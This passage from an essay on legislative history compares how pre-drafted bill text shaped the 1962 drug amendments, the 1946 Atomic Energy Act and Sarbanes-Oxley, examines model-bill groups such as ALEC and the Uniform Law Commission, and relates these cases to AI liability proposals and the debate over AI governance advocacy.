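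Congress has also returned to liability. On October 1, 2026, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A Senate draft from September could matter more to the states because it would override state AI laws and give AI companies a duty of care, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on the draft's final wording, Congress could make the ARCH Act unusable before any state has filled in the blank.

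## Three American laws for which text was waiting: drugs in 1962, atomic energy in 1946, accounting in 2002

Years may pass before any legislature wants a model bill like the ARCH Act. Congress took up drug safety in 1962, atomic energy in 1945 and accounting fraud in 2002 soon after a public shock, and each time somebody had already drafted legislation. Much of the draft text on drugs and accounting became law. The atomic energy draft, which the president supported, lost to a bill that its opponents wrote afterwards.

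### Drugs: Kefauver's bill and thalidomide

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who wanted cheaper medicine, chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee. It was investigating industries where a few large companies seemed to set prices without much competition, beginning with steel and moving on to prescription drugs. An account from the time, held by the University of Arizona Libraries, gives an example from the hearings. A tablet of prednisolone, an arthritis drug, cost 1.6 cents to make and sold for 29.8 cents, so a patient who took it steadily paid about $30 a month for pills that cost $1.50 to make.

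In 1961 Kefauver introduced S. 1552. Its most controversial part would have changed patent law to make companies license their drugs to competitors for a royalty after three years. The bill also dealt with whether drugs worked, how companies labeled them and who could manufacture them.

Some of these other provisions came from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), the parent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Theodore Ellenbogen, the lawyer who drafted most of HEW's food and drug bills, described their origins in an interview, the National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974). HEW officials mentioned several amendments the department was considering when they testified before Kefauver's subcommittee, although department witnesses weren't supposed to discuss proposals the administration hadn't cleared. Kefauver put the ideas into his bill. One would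 have made companies prove that a new drug was effective before selling it. Another would have extended government batch certification from five groups of antibiotics to all of them.

Ellenbogen had also drafted a large bill covering drugs, food, cosmetics and medical devices. He would have preferred several small bills, because the last large one, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, had taken three Congresses to pass. HEW never sent his large bill to Congress. By Ellenbogen's account, Kefauver did everything he could at the White House to keep the administration from submitting a rival bill, and HEW eventually gave Congress parts of the text informally.

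Ellenbogen had reason to stress HEW's role, and he rewrote much of the interview transcript. He couldn't remember whether he had drafted the large bill in 1961 or 1962, while the interviewer, the historian Richard McFadyen, dated it to 1960. McFadyen suspected Kefauver's hearings had prompted the officials to act, but Ellenbogen insisted the timing was a coincidence. Whoever was right, Congress had more than one text to choose from by the summer of 1962.

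Kefauver lacked votes. Few people in Congress had listened to his calls for new drug laws, according to an FDA history, and Capital & Main reports that industry lobbying had blocked any progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee was weakening his bill when, on July 15, 1962, the Washington Post published a front-page story about Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer who had refused to approve thalidomide. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children in Europe.

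On July 30 the FDA announced that 1,229 physicians, all but one of them in the United States, had received test samples of thalidomide, according to *Senate Hearing on Thalidomide Called by Sen. Humphrey*. Two days later President Kennedy asked Congress for stronger laws and said "we ought to be tougher" on experimental drugs, according to *President Proposes Stronger Drug Laws*. TIME's *Medicine* (1962) reported that both chambers passed the final bill unanimously. Kennedy signed it on October 10, 87 days after the Post's story.

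| Provision | Origin | Result in October 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a new drug is effective | HEW officials, then Kefauver's bill | Enacted |
| Certification of all antibiotics | HEW officials, then Kefauver's bill | Enacted |
| Generic name on the label, as large as the brand name | Probably Kefauver | Enacted, but at half the size |
| Official generic names | Probably Kefauver | Enacted as a power that the government may use |
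| Federal licenses for drug manufacturers | Kefauver | Replaced by registration and inspection |
| Compulsory licensing of drug patents | Kefauver | Dropped |
| Patients' consent to experimental drugs | Added after the thalidomide story | Enacted, with exceptions for doctors' judgment |

Most of the act had little to do with thalidomide. Kelsey had kept the drug off the market under the 1938 law, which already required companies to show that a drug was safe. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so a rule requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped it. The rules on consent and experimental drugs were a more direct response, because the American victims had received the drug from doctors who were testing it.

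The effectiveness rule was nevertheless one of the act's most important parts. Before 1962 the FDA could consider effectiveness only when it decided that a drug couldn't be safe unless it worked, according to another FDA history. The act also required the agency to review the drugs it had approved since 1938 for safety alone. By 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of those products ineffective. Companies also had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, and the agency had 180 days to decide, according to the FDA's summary. Under the old law, a company could start selling if the agency did not object in time.

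McFadyen notes that Congress deleted most of Kefauver's pricing provisions, and Wilkening (2021) writes that the law diverged significantly from what Kefauver had intended. Both McFadyen and TIME thought that thalidomide, not Kefauver's long investigation, got the law passed. TIME criticized Kefauver's proposals as a straitjacket for the industry. McFadyen did not share that objection, but still doubted that Congress would have passed anything without the thalidomide scandal.

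In 1962, therefore, HEW and Kefauver had already supplied the text, and Kefauver was a very persistent sponsor, but the bill needed an event to get it through Congress. The thalidomide scare was that event, though it helped only some of the provisions. Frightened parents gave Congress a reason to strengthen the FDA but not to weaken drug patents, and the companies that owned the patents were still lobbying.

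### Atomic energy: the first bill loses

The War Department had a draft bill on atomic energy before the public knew the atomic bomb existed. On July 19, 1945, three days after the first test explosion in New Mexico and 18 days before Hiroshima, the Interim Committee, a secret group that advised the Secretary of War, discussed the draft. Kenneth Royall, a brigadier general, and William Marbury, a private attorney whom the department had consulted, had written it. Two lieutenants, both lawyers, had been gathering material on the subject in New York for some time.

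*Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945) describes the draft, under which a nine-member commission would control atomic energy, with two seats for Army officers and two for Navy officers. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted only civilians on the commission. Royall answered that atomic energy was mainly a military matter. He also thought Congress would probably act faster if the commission's membership reflected this.

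Conant worried about the commission's sweeping powers over research. He wanted universities to be able to experiment with small amounts of material. Another member, Karl Compton, suggested setting the limit by the amount of energy an experiment released. The committee agreed that the bill should require the commission to define such a "quantitative borderline". Bush objected that the censorship provisions were too broad. He also pointed out that the bill would conflict with his proposed science foundation unless it left basic research to the universities. The committee asked the two lieutenants to produce a new draft.

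The committee had therefore heard the main objections to the bill, military influence and secrecy, more than two months before anyone introduced it. The redraft did not settle them. *The May-Johnson Bill* reports that the redraft reached President Truman through the State Department after the war ended, and that the affected agencies approved it. On October 3 Truman urged Congress to act. According to EBSCO's account, the chairmen of the two military affairs committees, Representative Andrew Jackson May and Senator Edwin Johnson, agreed to sponsor the lawyers' text, which became known as the May-Johnson bill.

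The bill started with unusually strong support. A president and two committee chairmen backed it, and the atomic bomb had just ended the war. Despite what they had said in July, Bush and Conant now testified that the commission needed its sweeping powers, as did General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project. Three of the best-known physicists on the project, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings.

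Scientists at the Manhattan Project's large laboratories in Chicago and Oak Ridge, Tennessee, organized against the May-Johnson bill. Some objected to its emphasis on secrecy, which, TIME reported, they took as a sign that the Army saw the atom mainly as a weapon. Edward Levi, a law professor at the University of Chicago, helped the Chicago group. Sources disagree about how widespread the opposition was. The Nuclear Museum says the vast majority of the project's scientists opposed the bill, while *The May-Johnson Bill* mentions only many of those at the two sites.

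Either way, there were enough of them to stop the bill. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that their protests flooded the House Military Affairs Committee, which began rewriting the text. When the committee sent the bill to the full House, TIME's *National Affairs* considered it certain to fail in that form. Truman withdrew his support before the end of the year.

The alternative came from Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut. McMahon persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy and became its chairman, which took the subject away from the military affairs committee. After daily hearings, he introduced S. 1717 on December 20, eleven weeks after Truman's message. Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition* names Byron Miller as one of the people most responsible for writing the law. AIP's catalog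 record *Byron S. Miller papers, 1941-1946* lists drafts of the legislation and links them to the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, part of the executive branch. The opponents of the War Department's bill thus had help from inside government too.

Groves fought the new bill. *The McMahon Bill* records that he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role too small. He also disliked the requirement that commissioners work full time, since he expected more eminent people to accept a part-time post. The Interim Committee had also wanted to pay commissioners by the day, but to protect the posts from political pressure.

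Truman backed McMahon in his *Letter to Senator McMahon* (February 1, 1946), where he asked Congress to pass a domestic law "with utmost speed" and wanted the commission to be ready to carry out international agreements. The Senate passed the bill on June 1, and the House passed it by 265 votes to 79 on July 20. Truman signed it on August 1.

The scientists got only part of what they wanted. McMahon's first version was close to their views, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The final act gave control to five civilian commissioners, but Congress added strict secrecy rules and a military committee that could object to the commission's decisions. The War Department lost its officers' seats but kept much of the secrecy it had sought in July 1945. The Interim Committee's name for the body, the Commission on Atomic Energy, became the Atomic Energy Commission.

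The War Department had text, sponsors and an event, but its bill still failed because the people whose work it would have controlled refused to accept it. Royall had defended the officers' seats as a way to get the bill through quickly, but military control became one of the main reasons Congress rejected it.

The scientists were in the opposite position. In October they had the public's attention and a strong objection, but no bill and no committee willing to write one. They most needed a sponsor. Once McMahon had a committee of his own, the replacement text took less than three months, much of it spent in hearings. Drafters without Miller's position in the government or his access to McMahon's committee might have needed much longer.

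### Accounting: Enron, then WorldCom

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a new regulator for auditors. It also set rules for how companies govern themselves, which Congress had mostly left to the states. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after revelations of false accounting, in which its auditor, Arthur Andersen, appeared to be involved. Committees in both chambers of Congress then began hearings.

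Republicans, who controlled the House, moved first. Representative Michael Oxley introduced a bill in February 2002, and the House passed it on April 24 by 334 votes to 90. In the Democratic-controlled Senate, Banking Committee chairman Paul Sarbanes wanted a stricter law. He needed until the end of May to satisfy the committee's Democrats and several more weeks to win over Michael Enzi, a Republican and the Senate's only certified public accountant. Phil Gramm, the committee's senior Republican, offered 77 of the 123 amendments that held up the bill. The committee approved it by 17 votes to 4.

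Even then the bill seemed likely to stall. The majority leader hoped at best for a vote after the August recess, and the bill's opponents thought the public had lost interest in Enron. But on June 26 a larger accounting fraud came to light at the telephone company WorldCom. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill on July 15 by 97 votes to 0. Negotiators for the two chambers kept nearly all of it and dropped most of the provisions that differed in Oxley's version. President George W. Bush signed the law on July 30, 34 days after the WorldCom news.

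This chronology comes mostly from *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano 2005), the best-known attack on the act. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued that Congress had taken old proposals "already in the policy soup" and presented them as remedies for Enron, though research available at the time suggested they wouldn't work. She explained this using Kingdon's account of policy windows. The two most important people were Arthur Levitt, who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) until early 2001, and Lynn Turner, his former chief accountant there. Both had proposals ready, and Sarbanes and other Democrats trusted them.

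Romano examined four rules, whose histories differ:

| Rule in the act | Before 2002 | How it got into the act |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors may not sell certain other services to companies they audit | Levitt sought a broad ban as SEC chairman and settled for a narrower one in November 2000 | Democrats took up Levitt's proposal |
| Only independent directors may sit on audit committees | Stock exchanges had required this since 1999, with exceptions | Turner and another former SEC official recommended it |
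| Chief executives must certify financial statements | Some other countries required it | Turner suggested it, and Bush proposed a similar rule a week later |
| Companies may not lend money to executives | Neither chamber's bill contained a ban | Senator Charles Schumer added it on the Senate floor |

The ban on loans is an exception to the pattern of ready-made text. Richard Breeden, a former SEC chairman, had suggested only that companies disclose such loans and let shareholders vote on the large ones. Sarbanes asked six other witnesses about the idea, and just one wanted a ban, so the committee chose disclosure. On July 9 Bush called on companies to stop lending to their officers. Schumer offered his amendment banning the loans on July 12, and the Senate accepted it at once without debate. In a severe enough crisis, Congress can write and adopt a new rule in days, though it may not examine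 the rule closely.

Senators barely discussed the other rules either, except for the one on auditors' services. By Romano's count, 21 senators mentioned that rule on the floor and only eight mentioned independent audit committees. Most senators who mentioned the less familiar rules were only listing what the bill contained.

### How strong was the evidence against the rules?

A company's audit committee is the part of its board that supervises its auditor. The 2002 act required every member to be independent, with no other paid role in the company. Romano collected 16 studies of whether complete independence helps. Ten found no benefit, one had mixed results and five found a benefit, but she considered three of those five unreliable.

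That count looks more one-sided than it is. Four of the ten negative studies measured companies' general performance, such as profits, but Congress's main purpose for the rule was to prevent false accounts. Of the 12 studies that dealt with the quality or honesty of accounts, six found no benefit, five found a benefit and one was mixed. Romano's case therefore rests heavily on her judgment of which studies were sound. She also warned that studies of this kind can't prove cause, because well-run companies may choose different directors.

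Only two studies of certification were relevant, and they disagreed. One found that investors learned nothing from it. The other found that early certification was good news for banks' parent companies, whose finances are hard for outsiders to judge. Romano accepted that the evidence was inconclusive and proposed making certification optional.

Romano's criticism is strongest on the ban on auditors providing other services to their clients. The overwhelming majority of the studies she reviewed did not find that fees for these services made audits worse, and a panel set up at Levitt's request had found no case in which they had. Supporters of the ban argued, plausibly, that an auditor who earns large consulting fees from a client will be reluctant to challenge its accounts. The SEC under Levitt dismissed the lack of evidence in 2000, writing that "[s]tudies cannot always confirm what common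 sense makes clear."

Only five of the 63 witnesses before Congress's two main committees mentioned any data on the question, and Romano found it embarrassing that those who knew the research had stayed silent. She conceded that much of the research she reviewed came out too late for Congress to use, though she thought enough was already available to justify caution. However, the panel's chairman testified that, according to a survey, people believed consulting work affected audits. A law intended to restore investors' confidence could reasonably take that belief into account.

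Romano attributed the haste to a falling stock market, an approaching election, and Republicans' fear of looking soft on corporate crime. Business leaders were also divided. The Business Roundtable, which represents large corporations, supported the Senate bill, while the Chamber of Commerce, which has many small members, opposed it. Romano recommended letting companies opt out of the rules and requiring Congress to review any emergency law periodically.

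Other law professors thought she had gone too far. In *Criticizing the Critics*, Brown (2006) agreed that the drafting was uneven and that Congress had not examined the act in the usual way. But he thought the attacks were so fierce largely because the act contradicted a theory many corporate law scholars held, that competition between states produced good rules. Brown thought the act had improved how companies were run, though he accepted that nobody yet had definitive data on whether some provisions were worth their cost. Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, also questioned the received view of the act.

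The age of the proposals can also count in their favor. Levitt's ban had gone through a public rulemaking at the SEC in 2000, where the accounting profession fought it hard. The senators who adopted it in 2002 had less than two weeks to debate the bill, but they already knew the arguments, and several had taken part in the earlier dispute. Levitt's ban therefore received more scrutiny than the loan ban did. But a proposal can circulate for years without improving, and the earlier scrutiny doesn't excuse the witnesses who left out contrary evidence.

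As with drugs, accounting reform had to wait for an event to force it, and one scandal was not enough. Enron led to a House bill and a slow-moving Senate bill, and WorldCom then pushed the Senate bill into law within five weeks. Ready proposals determined much of what the law contained, but they could not have passed without the scandals. Levitt had tried to ban the same services in 2000, when he ran the SEC and could issue the rule himself. Without a scandal, he had to settle for a narrower rule that left out two services the SEC had proposed to ban.

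## Organizations that keep model bills in stock

Kefauver and Levitt had each prepared proposals for a problem they already knew well. Some American organizations instead keep model bills on dozens of subjects, so they don't have to guess which one lawmakers will take up next. The best studied is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which conservative activists founded in 1973. In the mid-2010s its members were a little under 2,000 state legislators, almost a third of the national total, and about 200 large companies.

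### How a bill gets into ALEC's collection

ALEC has task forces on subjects such as education, energy and taxes, and a model bill goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Drafting.** A company, think tank, lawyer or legislator writes a text.
2. **Circulation.** Task force members receive the draft before they meet. In 2011 they got it 35 days ahead, according to a packet that an ALEC official sent out (Jones (2011), in *35 Day Mailing*).
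3. **Task force vote.** Legislators and private members meet together but vote separately, as Education Week (2012) reported.
4. **Board approval.** A board made up only of elected officials accepts or rejects the text.
5. **Distribution.** ALEC publishes the bill and promotes it at its meetings, and legislators introduce it at home under their own names.
6. **Expiry.** A model lapses after ten years unless members renew it.

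The last rule comes from ALEC's *Transparency and Public Engagement* (2013), a statement it updated in October 2026. The statement also says that only elected officials can introduce a proposal. But the 2011 agenda listed a Philip Morris International representative to present two draft resolutions, and an employee of the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, to present three model laws. ALEC may have changed its rules since then, or a legislator may have formally introduced the drafts while the presenters explained them.

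*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, a 2014 paper by the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, gives more evidence of corporate control. It quotes ALEC's own policy director as saying that outside sources, companies and lawyers wrote most of the bills. It also cites a New York Times report, based on meeting minutes, that companies had sometimes blocked drafts that most of the legislators present wanted.

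Companies also provide most of ALEC's funding. Legislators paid $50 a year in dues, while companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000, and some gave far more by sponsoring events. In the doctoral dissertation *Whose Bills?*, Hertel-Fernandez (2016) put ALEC's annual budget at about $6 million to $8 million. Besides drafting bills, ALEC has used the money to answer legislators' research requests, which it put at 100 to 200 a month in the early 1990s, and to supply expert witnesses for hearings.

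Gene Whisnant, a Republican in the Oregon legislature, was a typical user of model bills. His staff was his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week during sessions. When Whisnant wanted to change how the state wrote its budget, ALEC staff flew in from Washington and briefed about 50 legislators, aides and business leaders. He then introduced ALEC's model legislation under his own name, and several of its provisions became law.

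ALEC often has several model bills on the same idea, some stricter than others. One of its models on union dues requires members to sign a form before any of their dues go to political spending, another bans payroll deductions for politics, and a third ends workers' contributions altogether. Legislators can choose the version that might pass in their state. Congressional offices that wanted a milder version of the Center for AI Policy's bill would have had to draft it themselves.

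ALEC's structure helps it agree on specific wording. The companies that care most about a subject dominate its task force, and the bigger contributors usually prevail when members disagree, whereas business associations with many kinds of members tend to settle for positions that offend nobody. ALEC's leaders took years to arrive at this arrangement. Hertel-Fernandez describes missteps, including a financial crisis, from its founding in 1973 until the late 1980s, and dates its most successful period from then until the mid-2000s.

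ALEC now has text on AI as well. At its 2025 annual meeting, ALEC approved 44 policies, 35 of them new, and said its library held more than 1,000. One of the new ones, the Right to Compute Act, would require any state restriction on the lawful use of computing to be narrowly tailored and demonstrably necessary for a compelling government interest. Montana had already passed a law with the same name. An agency that licensed training runs would have trouble meeting that test, though a legislature that wanted licensing could override the earlier statute.

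In March 2026, ALEC released a guide with seven model AI policies and a warning against broad licensing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). Opponents of licensing had model state legislation ready several months before the Future of Life Institute published its liability bill.

### Who copies the bills

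For the dissertation, Hertel-Fernandez collected nearly 1,000 ALEC models from leaks, libraries and archives. He used a computer program to compare them with about 2.4 million state bills and resolutions from the mid-1990s to 2013, based on shared two- and three-word sequences and similar topics. He also trained the program on 312 proposals from two progressive groups so that it could distinguish ALEC's text from other model legislation.

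Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, report the totals. Legislators had derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones from ALEC's models, which is less than 1% of all the bills in each group. About 15% of the copied bills became law, and the true share may be higher because the researchers had no enacted text for eight states. Some subjects did much better than others:

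| Subject | Introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 229 | 72 | 31% |
| Education | 2,065 | 414 | 20% |
| Health care | 2,839 | 427 | 15% |
| Guns | 322 | 30 | 9% |
| Labor unions | 373 | 15 | 4% |

Hertel-Fernandez argues that ALEC is most successful when few people are paying attention. The table is consistent with this, since guns and unions attract organized opponents, but states with fewer journalists were no more likely to copy ALEC's bills.

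The best predictor of how many ALEC bills a state introduced and enacted was the resources its legislators had. Hertel-Fernandez combined legislators' pay, the length of their sessions and spending on the legislature into one measure. Moving from the lowest score, Wyoming's, to the highest, California's, predicted 14 fewer ALEC bills introduced and four fewer enacted, a large difference given that a typical state introduced about nine and enacted about two. Party control made little difference in the 1990s but mattered by about 2008, after ALEC had lost most of its Southern Democratic members.

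Individual legislators showed the same pattern in the 2014 article, which used a leaked 1995 ALEC scorecard and covered members in ten states. ALEC models made up a predicted 17% of the bills backed by legislators with no committee leadership post, but only 7% for those with three or more. For the most conservative members, the figures were 35% and 10%. Leadership posts made no clear difference for the most liberal members. A shortage of staff made conservatives more likely to use ALEC's bills but had little effect on those who disagreed with the bills. The percentages are far above 1% probably because they count every bill a member cosponsored, and a popular bill has many cosponsors.

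These studies can show that legislators copied wording, but not that ALEC changed their minds. A conservative legislature might have passed a similar law in its own words. ALEC also bases some models on existing state laws, as it may have done with the Right to Compute Act, so a model and a law that match could both come from an earlier law. The 1995 scorecard covers a single year and came from an organization with an interest in looking successful, although Hertel-Fernandez matched nearly all of its claims in the ten states to actual laws.

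Some of the copied laws had measurable effects. Between 1995 and 2012, states enacted 12 ALEC bills aimed at public employees' unions. Four or more years later, the share of public employees in unions was about three percentage points lower than Hertel-Fernandez's model would have predicted without them.

### The 2019 investigation and the case against copying

In 2019 USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation of model bills from all kinds of organizations. The newspapers' program compared known models with nearly a million bills from the 50 states and Congress. It found at least 10,000 bills from the previous eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely. Industry groups had written over 4,000 of them, and more than 2,100 of the 10,000 became law. Mississippi had more copied bills than any other state, according to The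 Rural Blog's *Investigation finds special interests wrote at least 10,000 bills* (2019).

The total is close to Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's, but their count covers one organization over almost two decades and includes bills that borrowed only part of a model. The newspapers counted near-verbatim copies from many organizations over a shorter period, so they missed any bill that took an idea and reworded it. One of the reporters said nobody had previously been able to say concretely how much legislation special interests write. Farrell (2019) disputed that claim in *The Lavatories of Democracy*, a review of Hertel-Fernandez's later book.

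The reporters' main complaint was hidden authorship. They interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew where the text had come from, 20 didn't know or said they had written at least part of it, and five insisted the work was their own. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, was stunned to learn that he had put his name to 72 copied bills, 13 of which became law. He had been the main sponsor of only one of the 72. Pennsylvania legislators sign on to one another's bills after reading a short memo, which doesn't have to identify the author of the text.

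The title of a model bill can also be misleading. ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act requires people with an asbestos-related cancer to seek money from compensation trusts before suing a company. This can take months, and many patients don't have that long to live. Legislators in at least 32 states introduced the bill, and 12 states enacted it. A lawyer who helped lead ALEC's task force on civil justice testified for it in at least 13 states, and in several of them nobody told the legislators about his connection to ALEC. He said the bill changed only when a claim was filed and that it protected companies from paying for harm they hadn't caused.

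Defenders of model bills reply that legislators have always got text from other people. A lawyer at the Giffords Law Center, which supports gun control, told the reporters, "This is how all laws are written." The investigation also found uncontroversial copies, such as bills to make voting easier for members of the military. ALEC's spokesman said that voters can remove a legislator who doesn't represent them, but that is a weak answer if voters can't find out who wrote the bill. The Center for Public Integrity's *If corporations write a bill, should lawmakers have to tell you?* reported that some critics want lawmakers to disclose who wrote it. Lawmakers could still use the text under such a rule.

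Secrecy has also been risky for ALEC itself. Its connection to "stand your ground" self-defense laws became a national controversy in 2012, after the shooting of the Florida teenager Trayvon Martin. The next year, ALEC released its model bills to the public for the first time, according to Education Week (2013). States had been using its text less since 2011.

A model bill may also fit a state's existing law badly. ALEC's *Model Policy* page said in 2014 that "one size does not fit all" and left it to legislators to decide what suited their communities. This is reasonable, but the legislators who rely most on model bills have the least help with adapting them. Professional drafters don't always provide that help. In 2017 the office of Wisconsin's Assembly speaker sent a Goldwater Institute model on campus speech to the legislature's lawyers and asked them to draft it "as stated". States can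 adapt bills, as New York did when it replaced SB 1047's references to California crimes.

### Abortion: bills written for the courts

Americans United for Life, a legal organization that opposes abortion, began in 1971, two years before the Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade*. Since the mid-2000s it has published *Defending Life*, an annual collection with dozens of model bills, explanations of the relevant court decisions and a ranking of the states. For most of that time states could not enforce a general ban, so many of the models covered narrower matters such as parental consent, what doctors must tell patients and standards for clinics.

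Anyone who drafts abortion bills has to follow the courts closely. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down Nebraska's ban on a method of later abortion that opponents call partial-birth abortion, because the definition could cover a more common procedure and the law had no exception for the woman's health. Congress passed a federal ban in 2003 that defined the method by specific anatomical points. It still had no health exception, but it included findings that the method was never medically necessary. The Court upheld the federal ban in 2007.

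Copying can also spread a legal defect. In 2014, Louisiana passed a law requiring doctors who performed abortions to have admitting privileges at a nearby hospital. Its wording was almost the same as that of a Texas law. The Supreme Court struck down the Texas requirement in 2016 and Louisiana's in 2020.

The law that led the Supreme Court to overrule *Roe* was based on a model from another organization, Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group that began in 1993. Mississippi's Gestational Age Act of 2018 prohibited most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy, with exceptions for medical emergencies and severe fetal abnormalities. Supreme Court precedent did not allow states to ban abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb, at roughly 24 weeks, so Mississippi was almost certain to lose in the lower courts, and it did. Its appeal gave the Supreme Court a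 chance to reconsider that rule, and on June 24, 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the Court upheld the act and overruled *Roe*.

Thirteen states then had trigger bans, laws written to take effect if *Roe* fell: Arkansas, Idaho, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas, Utah and Wyoming. South Dakota passed its ban in 2005, 17 years before *Dobbs*, and Wyoming passed its ban three months before the ruling. The bans differed in their penalties and exceptions, so they weren't copies of one model. Some applied at once, while others required an official to certify the ruling or set a waiting period of about a month. State judges blocked several, including those in Utah and Wyoming. Mississippi's trigger ban, passed in 2007, took effect in July and made the 15-week limit upheld in *Dobbs* largely irrelevant.

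A trigger ban goes further than a model bill because the legislature has already voted for it. Supporters didn't need to find a sponsor or win a majority in the weeks after *Dobbs*. The method works only if drafters can name the triggering event precisely in advance. A Supreme Court decision overruling a named case is about as precise as a trigger can be, whereas the thalidomide scare or the Enron fraud would have been very hard to define beforehand. The method also requires legislators willing to vote for a law that may never take effect, and these thirteen states had large majorities opposed to abortion.

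### The Uniform Law Commission and the progressive groups

State governments run the oldest of these organizations, the Uniform Law Commission, which dates from 1892. The states appoint its roughly 350 commissioners, who are lawyers, judges, legislators and law professors and aren't paid for this work. The commission aims to give states the same law where differences cause problems, such as when a sale or a debt crosses a state line. A committee drafts each act in open meetings, and the full commission reviews it line by line, normally at two or more annual meetings. The states then vote, with one vote each. To pass, an act needs a majority of the states present and at least 20 states in all.

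The procedure is slow, but it answers much of the criticism of ALEC, since anyone can find out who drafted an act and why. The commission's first big success was a law on checks and promissory notes, which it approved in 1896 and every state had adopted by the mid-1920s. It later wrote the Uniform Commercial Code with the American Law Institute. Pennsylvania became the first state to enact the code in 1953, and nearly every other state followed within 15 years.

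The Uniform Law Commission had been working on rules for organ donation since the mid-1960s, so its draft was well timed when surgeons performed the first human heart transplant in December 1967. The commission approved the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act the next summer, and every state had adopted it by 1973. Few people opposed letting adults donate their organs. Careful drafting has achieved much less where states saw little need for a common rule. For example, no state adopted the commission's Uniform Land Transactions Act of 1975.

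Progressive groups have tried to build their own version of ALEC, an effort Hertel-Fernandez covers in a chapter titled "Feisty Chihuahuas versus a Big Gorilla". In 2012 the law professor Joel Rogers founded ALICE, a library of model bills that became part of the State Innovation Exchange two years later. The exchange offers progressive legislators model policies, research and training. It has had some success, and its ban on smoking in workplaces was the one copied bill that Murt led. But most of the copied bills in the 2019 count, and an even larger share of those that became law, came from industry and conservative groups.

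The progressive groups had model bills too, so a lack of bills doesn't explain the difference between them and ALEC. Hertel-Fernandez told the reporters that the groups hadn't invested enough in relationships with legislators. ALEC approaches legislators when they are first elected and sees them again at meetings every year. The comparison is a little unfair to the State Innovation Exchange, which was only five years old in 2019, because ALEC hadn't accomplished much at that age either.

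| Organization | Began | Main success | Years until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Law Commission | 1892 | Law on checks and notes, approved in 1896; first enactment of the commercial code, 1953 | 4 and 61 |
| Americans United for Life | 1971 | A record number of state abortion restrictions, 2011; end of *Roe*, 2022 (both with many other groups) | 40 and 51 |
| ALEC | 1973 | Wide use of its bills from the late 1980s | About 15 |
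| Alliance Defending Freedom | 1993 | Mississippi's law, 2018 | 25 |
| State Innovation Exchange | 2014 | Nothing on ALEC's scale by 2019 | – |

The Center for AI Policy was spending about $1.6 million a year when it ran out of money, a quarter or a fifth of ALEC's budget in the mid-2010s. ALEC survived its own financial crisis, but it could offer companies bills that might save them money. The Center for AI Policy wanted to regulate the companies with the most money at stake, so it had to depend on foundations and donors.

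## The dispute over whether missing text was the obstacle

As the Center for AI Policy ran out of money in 2025, Jason Green-Lowe published the fullest argument that the AI safety field lacked usable documents. In the series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he called a policy "orphaned" if nobody was taking it to people with the power to adopt it. The first post was partly a fundraiser for the center, and the series urged donors to move money from research to advocacy, which was the center's work. Green-Lowe disclosed this interest, but it is a good reason to check his figures.

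He based the ratio of researchers to advocates on job titles. Using LinkedIn and the websites of organizations he knew, he counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and people in government relations or communications as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups. This gave him the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance, or 3.6 to one. He left out his own staff of ten because they would probably soon need jobs in other fields. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1 to one. He also left out British institutes, which employ many researchers. He didn't publish the list, though he said anyone could rebuild it from public pages in a few hours.

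The ratio is weak evidence about 2023, because Green-Lowe made the count two years later and wasn't measuring drafting. It would count a policy analyst who spent all year writing a bill as a researcher, and a communications director who did no drafting as an advocate.

Green-Lowe's explanation of why finished text matters is more persuasive. A congressional staffer who worked 3,000 hours a year and covered six subjects, each with 20 topics and 25 competing proposals per topic, would have one hour a year for each proposal, or perhaps 20 to 30 minutes after interruptions. Real staffers don't divide their time evenly, but an office with half an hour to spare will probably prefer a written bill to a paper comparing several options.

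Drafting also raises questions that a general paper can avoid. Congressional staff often asked which department would run the center's proposed office. To answer them, the group talked to employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and learned that the institute didn't regulate companies and had no interest in enforcing AI safety rules. But Green-Lowe didn't insist on statutory text. He praised the Federation of American Scientists' early-warning proposal because it specified a budget, a staff and a home for the new office, which would be enough for congressional attorneys to write a bill.

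### Which ideas deserve a draft

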